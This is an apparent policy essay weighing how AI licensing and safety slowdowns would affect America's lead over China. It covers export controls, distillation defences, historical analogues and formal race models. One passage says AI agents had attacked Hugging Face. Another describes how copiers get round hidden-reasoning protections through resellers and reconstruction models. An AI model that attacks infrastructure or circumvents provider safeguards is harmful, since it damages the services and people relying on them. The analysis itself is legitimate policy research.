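The United States has recently made chips and model outputs harder for Chinese companies to get. After it threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require permits for exporting AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. The Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Zhipu has reportedly postponed its next releases because it lacks advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware. DeepSeek is trying to move to Huawei's chips, but Huawei's next chip offers a small fraction of the computing power of NVIDIA's newest.

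Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, the most useful part for anyone trying to copy them, and look for suspicious patterns of requests. Anthropic's early evidence suggests this has reduced the data copiers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

Copiers can still get round these defences. Resellers in China provide access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

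Programming ability is especially hard to protect from copying. When an AI agent edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can see each step, and a copier can check the code by running it. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers appear to have copied most in programming, and it is where they are closest to American developers. Programming is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

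Cutting off copying would widen the United States' lead over China, but an American slowdown would then slow China less. Suppose a complete cut-off eventually doubled the lead from 6.5 months to 13 and reduced the share of the slowdown passed on to China from half to nothing. If the United States moved at half its normal pace, China would still draw level after 13 / 0.5 = 26 months, the same as if copying had continued. But Chinese developers who could no longer copy would probably advance more slowly even without an American slowdown, a large benefit to the United States that this comparison leaves out. At the 53% of full American pace that Parrack's figures imply, they would gain almost nothing on an American industry running at half speed.

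However fast its research, a country could lose its lead overnight if a spy stole a model's weights. Parrack argues that American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign government, and that slowing down would give them time to do so. He adds that rushing can itself cause delays. OpenAI lost weeks or months this year to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might reduce overall speed little or not at all. That is possible, but a few bad months at one company are not enough to establish that a slower pace would have prevented the failures.

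### Amodei's limit on pacing

Amodei accepts most of the competition argument and still wants to slow down. In June 2026, he proposed testing modelled on aviation safety in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, with a government power to block dangerous releases. By September he thought that was too little. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the growth of capabilities itself, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and AI agents had attacked Hugging Face.

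The September essay describes pacing as giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training. The essay proposes three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the domestic part into principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from developing its successors without human involvement.

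In a passage that the researcher Zilan Qian quotes, Amodei writes that how much democracies can slow down by themselves will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If democracies slowed down by more than that lead, he says, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

This is correct if China does not slow down at all, but too strict if part of the slowdown passes on. A total slowdown of *D* months reduces the lead by *D*(1 − *a*) months, so the most the United States can afford is

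D = L / (1 − a)

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger. With a lead of 6.5 months, the United States could delay by one year without falling behind only if its slowdown also slowed China by at least 46% as much. A two-year delay would require 73%. With a nine-month lead, the thresholds are 25% for one year and about 63% for two. A one-year delay is therefore feasible under fairly optimistic assumptions about how much China's progress depends on America's. Two years would probably require a longer lead or an agreement with Beijing.

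Amodei supports talks with China on safety but also wants the democracies' lead to be as large as possible. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei's second essay backs three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. In May, Anthropic had claimed that stricter controls on chips and distillation could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". If so, the United States could slow down by a year without being overtaken, even if China did not slow down at all. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in those controls, because Chinese companies copy the models it sells. A larger lead would also take time to build.

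### Whether any lead would feel sufficient

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that a larger lead would persuade Washington to slow down. People in Washington told her that stricter export controls would make the country comfortable slowing down, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how large a lead would be enough. Judging by the policies they supported, they wanted the largest lead possible. She argues that the "but China" objection is more a psychological obstacle than a matter of capabilities, and that trying to get further ahead first can postpone regulation for ever.

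Part of the problem, in her view, is that people worried about China's progress bring in strengths that would make little difference during a slowdown. She examines several of them:

- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But industry uses almost two thirds of it, and what limits Chinese AI is the supply of advanced chips and memory. More power wouldn't provide those.
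- Some prominent researchers have returned to China from America. But of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- China's government can collect enormous amounts of data on its citizens. Developers increasingly improve their models in a later stage of training that needs specialised material, much of which Chinese laboratories still buy. By one estimate, that stage's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power will have risen from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026.

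She is probably right about electricity and raw data, at least over a year or two. The evidence on talent is more mixed. 80,000 Hours notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China and a growing number stay there. A count of those who had emigrated by 2019 wouldn't include new graduates who never leave.

Her question about how much lead is enough has an answer once someone specifies how long the slowdown should last. A slowdown of *D* months needs a lead of *D*(1 − *a*) months, where *a* is the share of the slowdown that passes to China, plus whatever lead the country wants left at the end. To slow down by a year and finish three months ahead, the United States would need a lead of 15 months if none of the slowdown passed to China, or nine if half did. Officials could disagree about those inputs and still agree on the lead required. A critic of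 regulation who won't name any sufficient lead is objecting for some reason other than the lead's size.

Some people who cite China's progress have also supported policies that help it. Sacks said that every month counted, but as the White House's AI chief he pushed to loosen limits on NVIDIA's sales abroad. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has warned that China is "nanoseconds behind" while asking to sell it more chips. They argue that selling would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That dependence would make it easier for Washington to slow China later by cutting off supply, but in the meantime the sales would shorten the American lead.

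### What milder rules would cost

Many safety rules would reduce a country's lead so little that the competition argument hardly applies to them. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander calculated what laws such as California's would cost. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, together spend about $20 million a year. He assumed that a large company would need $25 million for such tests, roughly a thousandth of the cost of training a frontier model. People at AI laboratories told him that paperwork, staff and delay would bring the total closer to 1%, and he added another 1% for later requirements such as outside audits.

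If the United States can train a model ten times as large as China's best, an extra cost of 2% reduces that to about 9.8 times. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years. On the same scale, the loss is

log(1.02) / log(10) ≈ 0.9% of the lead

or between three and six days.

This is a good answer to the claim that reporting rules will let China win. It doesn't answer the same claim about strict licensing, because a licence that took a year to obtain, or that no developer could get, would cost far more than 2%. Alexander also warns that rules for those who use AI could do real damage. Colorado's AI law of 2024 required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess it for discrimination every year and to offer appeals. Such duties fall on thousands of small users, who aren't helped by an advantage in chips, and he thinks China's best chance of beating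 America is in putting AI to use.

A pause at a single company can also set the country back less than it sets back the company. Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

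But Anthropic's American competitors did not have to wait. If one of them is two weeks behind, it will catch up in two weeks, and the American lead over China will shrink by only two weeks. For the same reason, a pause at one company gives everyone else little extra time to prepare for more dangerous models. A development licence that bound every American company would provide more time but use up more of the lead.

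## Whether firms, researchers and customers move abroad

The calculations so far assume that American developers stay in the United States and accept the licence. Critics argue that many developers would leave, along with researchers and customers. Some of these moves are much easier than others. A customer can switch to a foreign model in an afternoon, and a company can withhold a new product from one country while selling it everywhere else. Researchers can join or collaborate with a foreign laboratory, usually over months or years. Moving a company's headquarters, staff and data centres takes the longest and costs the most, so the departure of customers is not evidence that companies will relocate.

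### Satellites licensed as weapons

Critics of export licensing often cite what happened to American satellite makers after 1999. Two of them, Hughes and Loral, had helped investigate Chinese rocket failures in the mid-1990s, and members of Congress feared that their advice had helped China's missile programme. In 1998 Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The change took effect on March 15, 1999, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

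A manufacturer then needed State Department approval to ship a satellite, and also to discuss its technical performance with the customer, arrange insurance (mostly in London) and talk to the ground crew who would fly it, according to *The effects of export control on the space industry*, a 2006 essay in The Space Review.

American satellite makers' market share fell quickly. It reached a record low of 45% in 2000, down 30 percentage points, according to a study reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. Measured by revenue, the share fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05, according to a 2007 government study summarised in *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), a report by the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security.

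Some customers left because of the licences. The Space Review reports that no Chinese operator bought a satellite subject to American export rules after the change, and that they placed more than six orders with European and Israeli makers instead. In 2003 Arabsat ordered two satellites from the European company Astrium instead of its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared licensing delays. The French manufacturer Alcatel began selling an "ITAR-free" satellite, supposedly built without American parts that needed a licence, and doubled its market share to more than 20% between 1998 and 2004.

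It is much less clear that licensing caused most of the decline. The market was so small that a few orders could change the shares a lot. Flight International counted 16 orders for European manufacturers in 2000 and 13 for American ones, an American share of 45%. If three of the European orders had gone to American companies, that share would have been 55%.

*The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) makes the best case against blaming the licences. The American share was already recovering by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while satellites were still under ITAR. The fall also coincided with the collapse of the dot-com boom, when the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt and a third, Teledesic, cancelled a large constellation. Manufacturers record revenue only when a satellite is launched, often three years or more after the order. The first ITAR-free satellite was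 launched in April 2005, so such satellites can explain very little of the drop in revenue up to that year.

By 2013 Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, had given up its range of ITAR-free satellites. The State Department found that the most profitable model had contained controlled American parts all along, because suppliers had neglected to get licences. Thales Alenia still spends more than $100 million a year in the United States, de Selding reports in *Thales Alenia Space*.

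The American share might have been higher without licensing, so Hoffner's figures don't show that licensing was harmless. In the 2007 study, companies blamed licensing problems for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales over four years, which Hoffner puts at 17% of the industry's foreign sales but only about 1% of its total revenue. The companies wanted looser rules, so they had a reason to overstate their losses. Still, the predictions of lasting damage were wrong. William Reinsch, a trade lobbyist, called the lost business "market share that is permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), two years before the American share reached 69%.

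Very few companies moved abroad because of export controls. Of the 3,780 organisations that answered a Bureau of Industry and Security survey, only 19 said that the controls had led them to relocate production or research outside the United States. The survey would have missed any that had left entirely, but among those that answered, lost foreign business was much more common than relocation. 336 organisations said they avoided exports covered by ITAR, and 128 said that the rules had helped to create foreign competitors.

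### Stem cell research after 2001

On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue. Scientists could use federal money only for cell lines that already existed. They could still work on new lines with private or state money, so the policy was milder than a licensing rule that makes unapproved research illegal.

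*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the effect by counting citations. The study took 16 important papers on these cells from before the policy and counted separately how many later American and foreign papers cited them. Science was spreading to other countries anyway, so for comparison the study did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a technique for silencing genes. That field also began with an American breakthrough in 1998, and no government had restricted its funding.

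An invented example shows how the comparison works. Suppose American papers citing the stem cell work had equalled foreign ones before 2001 and fell to half as many afterwards, while in RNA interference they fell from equal to 80%. The effect of the policy is then

0.5 / 0.8 − 1 = −37.5%

Furman and colleagues estimated that American output fell 35 to 40% short of what they would have expected without the policy. The shortfall was largest in 2002 and 2003, at about 59%, and averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007, though by 2007 they could no longer detect one. Researchers at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, and the shortfall was smaller for papers with foreign co-authors than for purely American ones. Well-funded scientists evidently found other money or foreign partners, while those at less prestigious institutions struggled.

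Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* that the policy had no significant overall effect. Americans contributed 34% of papers on human embryonic stem cells between 1999 and 2010, the same as their share in RNA interference and more than their 29% share of other stem cell research. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because both teams found an early dip followed by a recovery. Vakili and colleagues' totals mostly reflect the later years, since only 42 of the 1,847 papers on these cells published by 2010 appeared in the first five years.

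The two studies differ more on the reasons for the recovery. Vakili and colleagues emphasise state funding, which reached $250 million in 2007, and California alone produced 30% of American papers. Furman and colleagues note that little of the state money had arrived when the recovery began.

A development licence that few applicants could get would be more like the rules in Germany, Japan and other countries that restricted the research itself, often by law. Vakili and colleagues found that ten such countries produced 11% of the papers on embryonic stem cells, but 28% of those on other stem cells. Countries with permissive rules produced 54% and 43%. Public attitudes in the restrictive countries may have discouraged some of this work even without a law. But the gap was large and lasted throughout the decade, whereas the American gap closed within about six years. Scientists can find other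 money to replace a government grant, but without permission they can do the work only by going elsewhere.

No comparable study exists for AI licensing, and international ties in AI research were changing before anyone proposed it. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) examined almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. It compared how often countries collaborated with and cited each other against what their output alone would predict. The United States and China had drifted apart since the 2000s. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States, while India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan moved closer to China and away from the United States. Anyone who attributes a later shift towards China to licensing would have to account for this existing trend.

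### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's temporary loss of ChatGPT in 2023 was a test of what happens when a government suddenly cuts off an AI service. On March 31, the country's data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI over the handling of personal data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. OpenAI restored access on April 28, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

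Economists compared Italian programmers with those in neighbouring countries, using public records on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They reached conflicting results:

| | Users studied | Period after the ban began | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Five working days | New software releases fell by about half for two working days, then recovered |
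| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Four working days | Less experienced programmers produced more; experienced ones did slightly less routine work |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | Eight weeks, including four after access returned | Output fell by 6.4% during the ban |

The first result, from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), is the weakest. It applied only to users who listed an employer, and other measures of their output showed no significant change. Releases are also rare. The chance that a user published one on a given day fell from about 2.4% to 1.2%. The two economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which found that less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban. They suggest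 that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, argue that a few days is too short a period to judge work that goes through cycles of design, testing and feedback. They followed programmers for eight weeks before the ban, during it and for four weeks afterwards, and found that beginners lost the most output. The longer period makes the 6.4% a more credible estimate of lasting harm, but it also leaves more time for something other than the ban to affect Italy. All three results understate the effect of losing AI altogether, because GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, stayed available.

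Many Italians also bypassed the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper found more searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, and more use of the anonymity network Tor. In effect, these customers moved abroad without travelling. A determined programmer can do this easily, but banks and listed companies often forbid it on their networks.

During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, some companies' share prices fell more than programmers' output. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in Italian companies whose work was more exposed to ChatGPT did about 9% worse than shares in less exposed ones, after comparing them with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Smaller and newer companies suffered more. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly.

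Four weeks without a chatbot can't directly have destroyed 9% of a company's value. If investors value a company at 15 times its annual profit, losing every euro of profit for four weeks would cost it only

(1/13) / 15 ≈ 0.5%

Investors may have expected stricter AI rules in Italy for years to come. That would fit Bertomeu and colleagues' finding that share prices had not rebounded two months after ChatGPT returned. Alternatively, something unrelated may have hurt the same companies. If the first explanation is right, uncertainty about future rules did far more damage than the ban itself.

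### Apps and investment under Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people rights over their personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. It doesn't require a licence, but it shows how companies respond to an expensive rule that covers a large market.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the disappearance of about a third of the available apps to GDPR, and found that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the missing apps were probably worthless or misused people's data, and the surviving apps became less intrusive. But the number of new apps that went on to succeed also fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s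 Data Protection Regulations*, so the law kept out some apps that people would have wanted.

Investment fell as well. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compared venture capital deals in Europe with those in the United States and the rest of the world. European companies got fewer deals and raised less money after the law took effect, and new companies and those selling to consumers did worst. A press release about the research, PR Newswire's *GDPR Data Regulation Hurts EU Economic Growth*, gives the declines as 26.1% in the number of monthly deals and 33.8% in the average amount raised. Together, those would cut the total by about half:

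(1 − 0.261) × (1 − 0.338) ≈ 0.49

These figures cover the first year or so, and the release says the long-run effect is unclear. They also don't show whether investment moved to the United States, because the gap between European and American investment would widen either way. If an investor moves $1 million from Paris to Boston, European investment falls and American investment rises, so the gap grows by $2 million. If the investor keeps the money instead, the gap still grows by $1 million.

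The app figures aren't evidence of relocation either, because the GDPR protects people in the EU wherever the developer is based. An app maker in Berlin gained little by moving to New York if it still wanted European users. Some developers instead dropped their apps or never launched them.

### AI products withheld from Europe

Large AI companies have responded to European rules by launching products late or not at all. Bertomeu and colleagues note that Google did not offer its Bard chatbot in the EU until July 13, 2023. *Innovation Can't Win*, an essay critical of AI regulation, reports that in 2024 Meta withheld the image-reading abilities of its Llama 3 models from the EU, and Apple delayed AI features there because of regulatory uncertainty. None of these companies had to relocate anything to avoid the rules, but European users had to wait for the products or go without them.

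Companies have an interest in blaming regulators for delays, and a product may be late for several reasons. The examples are still good evidence that rules affect launches, because the same products were already on sale elsewhere.

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Within days he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. That September the company announced an office in Dublin, and in 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which Meta refused to sign.

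OpenAI's threat was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour. But the AI Act, as adopted, requires developers of the largest models to test them and manage their risks, and does not make them wait for permission before release. OpenAI's decision to stay shows that it could accept those duties. It might have decided differently about a licence that took a year to obtain.

### Foreign customers and Chinese open-weight models

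The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off its two best models gave customers a new reason to worry about depending on an American company. But there is little public evidence on how many foreign customers switched suppliers. Those who wanted to keep using American models could still buy Anthropic's older ones or OpenAI's.

MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, argues that the order revealed a "kill switch" for American AI, and that Washington will now struggle to persuade other countries to stop using Chinese models. Open-weight models have an advantage here because no government can remotely switch off a model that a customer has already downloaded.

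For most customers, the risk of another shutdown would not by itself justify a worse model. If the American government cut off a model for 18 days every year, the customer would lose it for about 5% of the time:

18 / 365 ≈ 4.9%

A replacement that was 10% less useful all year would be a worse choice. The comparison is different for a business that can't tolerate a sudden interruption, such as a hospital or an airline. Even then, it usually makes sense to keep a second model ready, so a foreign customer could adopt a Chinese model without giving up its American one.

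Chinese open-weight models were popular before the order, including in the United States. MacCarthy cites the analyst Paul Kedrosky's figure that they account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Airbnb reportedly uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, and the delivery company DoorDash and the programming tool Cursor also use Chinese models.

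OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models and prices, and its data leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the figure probably overstates the Chinese share of all business use. But the data also leave out companies that run a downloaded model on their own computers. The figure is a snapshot from about the time of the order, so it can't show whether the order increased Chinese use. The low prices of Chinese models and the freedom to modify them are enough to explain much of their popularity.

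If a licence kept the best American models off the market for a year, customers could switch to Chinese models, which many businesses already know how to use. American officials could restrict those too. The Defense Department and some other agencies already ban Chinese models from government systems, and MacCarthy expects wider limits. Chinese customers can also be blocked from using American models. These are popular with Chinese researchers, who reach them through foreign proxies, but the Chinese authorities have recently told users to remove Anthropic's models, citing a risk of American surveillance.

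### What keeps frontier developers in place

Leaving would be much harder for a frontier developer than for its customers. It needs a huge number of advanced chips in data centres with enough electricity to run them, and it can't move the chips or the data centres quickly. It could rent computing power abroad, as Chinese companies have done in Malaysia. But most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so a developer that needs the largest clusters would find few elsewhere.

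The American government also controls exports of the chips. OpenAI's large data centre project in Abu Dhabi, announced in May 2025, depended on an agreement between the American and Emirati governments. A company that moved abroad to avoid needing an American licence would therefore need American permission to equip its data centres there, unless it could manage with Chinese chips. It could also need permission to take an existing model with it. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic covered exports of the models themselves, and sending the weights to a foreign data centre is much more clearly an export than letting a foreigner use a chatbot.

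Money and staff can move more easily. Investors can put capital into a foreign company, and Gulf states have plenty of their own. Researchers can move too, though many have families and some have spent years getting American visas. A foreign government could recruit a few dozen of the best people for far less than it would cost to build a rival to the American data centres. That would transfer know-how even if no company moved.

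New companies can locate abroad more easily than established ones, because a founder who hasn't yet hired anyone or signed a lease can choose Toronto or London at little extra cost. Jia, Jin and Wagman also found that Europe's newest companies lost the most investment. An established developer may expand abroad gradually, keeping its headquarters in San Francisco but putting its next data centre or research team in another country. A strict licence is therefore more likely to change where the industry grows than to make many companies leave at once.

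### When a licence follows the company

Whether a developer gains anything by leaving depends on what the licence covers. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model is worth $10 billion at launch and loses half its value every six months, and that half of its sales are to American users. Suppose also that the licence is certain to be granted but takes 12 months, and that foreign rivals do not wait. The table leaves out the cost of moving.

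| What the American licence covers | Value if the company stays | Value if it moves | Gain from moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to American users, by any company | $6.25 billion | $6.25 billion | None |
| The same, plus foreign sales by American-based companies | $2.5 billion | $6.25 billion | $3.75 billion |
| Training in the United States | $2.5 billion | $10 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Training, with models trained abroad without a licence barred from the American market | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |

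A release licence for sales to Americans gives a company no reason to move, because it would have to wait for the licence wherever it was based and could sell abroad immediately without moving. A development licence is easier to escape, since it applies only to training inside the country. Congress could reduce the incentive to move by banning the sale of any model to Americans unless its developer had met equivalent conditions before training it.

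That would keep companies in the country only if the wait were short enough. Let *m* be the share of a model's value that comes from the American market. As before, a company that stays and waits *T* months keeps 2^(−*T*/*h*) of the value, where *h* is the half-life. One that leaves and gives up the American market keeps 1 − *m*. Leaving pays, before moving costs, if

T > h × log₂(1 / (1 − m))

The limit is six months if half of sales are in the United States and the half-life is six months. It rises to a little over ten months if the US share of sales is 70%.

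A ban on unlicensed models would be hardest to enforce against open-weight ones. MacCarthy suggests requiring the businesses that distribute models, such as cloud companies and GitHub, to check that foreign open-weight models have passed American safety tests before hosting them. This would stop most ordinary businesses from using an uncertified model, but people could still download it from a foreign site.

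A small country has much less power to impose its licence on a company that moves abroad. If the country accounted for 5% of a developer's sales and required a licence before training, the developer would lose less by leaving that market than by delaying the whole model by more than about two weeks. Italy, a mid-sized market, got OpenAI to change ChatGPT in 2023, but its order affected only Italian users and enforced a privacy law that regulators across the EU could also have used against the company.

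## Whether keeping the lead is worth the added risk

If most frontier developers stayed in the United States, the main strategic drawback of a strict licence would be a shorter lead over China. This is a case against licensing only if a lead in AI brings a strategic advantage and losing it would do more harm than the licence prevents.

### How a lead could become an advantage

A country benefits from a better model only when somebody uses it, and the most immediate use is hacking. A model that finds unknown flaws in software can help a government break into foreign networks and help defenders repair their own. This advantage lasts until rival models can find the same flaws, and the best open-weight models are only six or seven months behind on hacking. Six months is long enough to copy a foreign ministry's files, but many organisations need longer to repair old systems. Governments can also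 lose control of their hacking tools. In 2017 North Korean hackers spread the WannaCry virus with a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency.

Armed forces can use AI to analyse intelligence, plan supplies and steer drones, but they adopt new technology slowly. Britain sent the first tanks into battle in 1916, yet in 1940 Germany defeated Allied armies that had more tanks, largely because it used its tanks better. A lead of several months in AI models could easily disappear in the same way. If the United States gets a model seven months before China but takes 36 months to put it into service, while China takes 24, China will have it in service five months earlier.

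A lead in models would also add little to economic growth by itself. Suppose AI adds two percentage points a year to growth, and one country always gets each new model seven months late. Its economy would be smaller by about

2 × 7/12 ≈ 1.2%

and the shortfall would not grow. Taking three years longer than a rival to put the same models to work would cost about 6%. American factories got their first public electricity supply in the 1880s but saw the big gains in productivity only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt them around electric motors.

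A short lead that matters little today could matter a great deal later if AI speeds up AI research. By METR's latest estimate, the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer 6.5 months ahead has models that can handle tasks about 3.5 times as long as its rival's can. If AI sped up research enough to cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would mean tasks about 90 times as long, though task length is not a measure of power.

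### How a race lowers safety

Even a valuable lead may not be worth keeping if that means skipping precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the standard mathematical model of this trade-off. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team whose capability minus *s* is highest wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

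A successful winner scores 1, and everyone scores 0 in a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival scores 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting a rival win, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* of risk for nothing, which costs *ε*/*n*. No team wants to change its choice once the gain equals the cost:

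s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

More teams and more hostility therefore both reduce safety. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know more. If *μ* is 2, the chances of disaster are:

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
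| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge increases the danger in this model because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When every team's capability is public, the leader always wins, but it can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. If it leads the second team by Δ, its safety level is Δ/*e*, again up to a maximum of 1, so it takes almost no precautions when a rival is close behind.

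The pattern has exceptions. If capability matters little and hostility is low, public knowledge of teams' capabilities can be safer than private knowledge. If capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk.

The formula Δ/*e* gives critics of licensing a good argument, because a leader that is further ahead can be more careful without losing. It also helps supporters, since a lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to take precautions, and a licence would require them. But if a licence required more precautions than the American lead allowed, a less careful Chinese developer could win.

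These results depend on the assumptions that the race has one finish line, each team chooses its safety level once, and precautions always slow teams down. Real developers can change their safety level later, and precautions sometimes save time by preventing failed training runs.

### When rules help and when they get in the way

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when rules would improve the outcome of a race. In its model, reckless developers work *v* times as fast as careful ones but have a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out their earnings. Developers tend to copy whoever earns more.

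Consider a short race for a very large prize between two developers. If both are careful, they share the prize. If both are reckless, they share it *v* times sooner but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Care is better for the pair if 1 > *v*(1 − *p*), which means

p > 1 − 1/v

Care may not spread even when it is better for both. Count half the prize as one unit. A careful developer gets one unit against another careful developer and nothing against a reckless one. A reckless developer gets two units against a careful rival and one against a reckless rival, multiplied by *v*(1 − *p*). Care therefore tends to win out only if 1 > 3*v*(1 − *p*), or

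p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If recklessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues find that regulation helps between them, because developers choose to be reckless even though they would be better off being careful. Above 78%, developers are careful without regulation. Below 33%, everyone is better off being reckless, and rules would only reduce earnings. The range in which regulation helps widens as the number of developers grows. In a long race, developers can be too careful, and encouraging risk may be better.

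A 33% chance of disaster is a strangely high threshold for regulating, and it follows from what the model counts as a disaster. A reckless developer can lose only what it has earned. Han and colleagues also tried spreading the loss among the racers, which left the thresholds for a short race unchanged, but their measure of welfare still covers only the developers. If a disaster also cost each developer ten times what it would earn in a careful race, care would be better for both whenever

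1.5 × (1 − p) − 10p < 1, or p > 4.3%

The model is therefore a useful warning against regulating harmless products, but it doesn't show that society should accept a large risk of catastrophe.

### When a country that is behind takes a gamble

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model a race between two states. In each period, a state can deploy a risky technology or wait to understand it better. Deploying a stronger version raises a state's chance of winning, but also the chance of a disaster that would be worse for both states than losing the race.

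They find that a state that is behind will usually wait if the two sides are only moderately hostile, or if it has little chance of winning. If it is both hostile and capable, it gambles. For example, suppose that waiting means a 90% chance of losing, while deploying now offers a 40% chance of winning, a 15% chance of disaster and a 45% chance of losing. Count a disaster as a loss of 1. A very hostile state, for which losing the race costs 0.8, compares

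waiting: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

deploying: 0.15 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.51

and deploys. If losing cost only 0.2, waiting would cost 0.18 and deploying 0.24, so it would wait. The very hostile state would also wait if deploying gave it only a 5% chance of winning.

A large American lead can therefore be dangerous or safe, depending on how close China is and how much it fears losing. Letting a hostile and capable rival catch up might make it more cautious, because it could then deploy a better-understood version of its AI. But a rival with no hope of winning might take more risks if the gap narrowed enough to give it a chance.

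Awkwardly for supporters of licensing, they also find that making a technology somewhat safer can raise the total risk, because states then deploy versions they would otherwise have held back. Their main model assumes that states eventually learn to use the technology without any risk, but they report similar results without that assumption.

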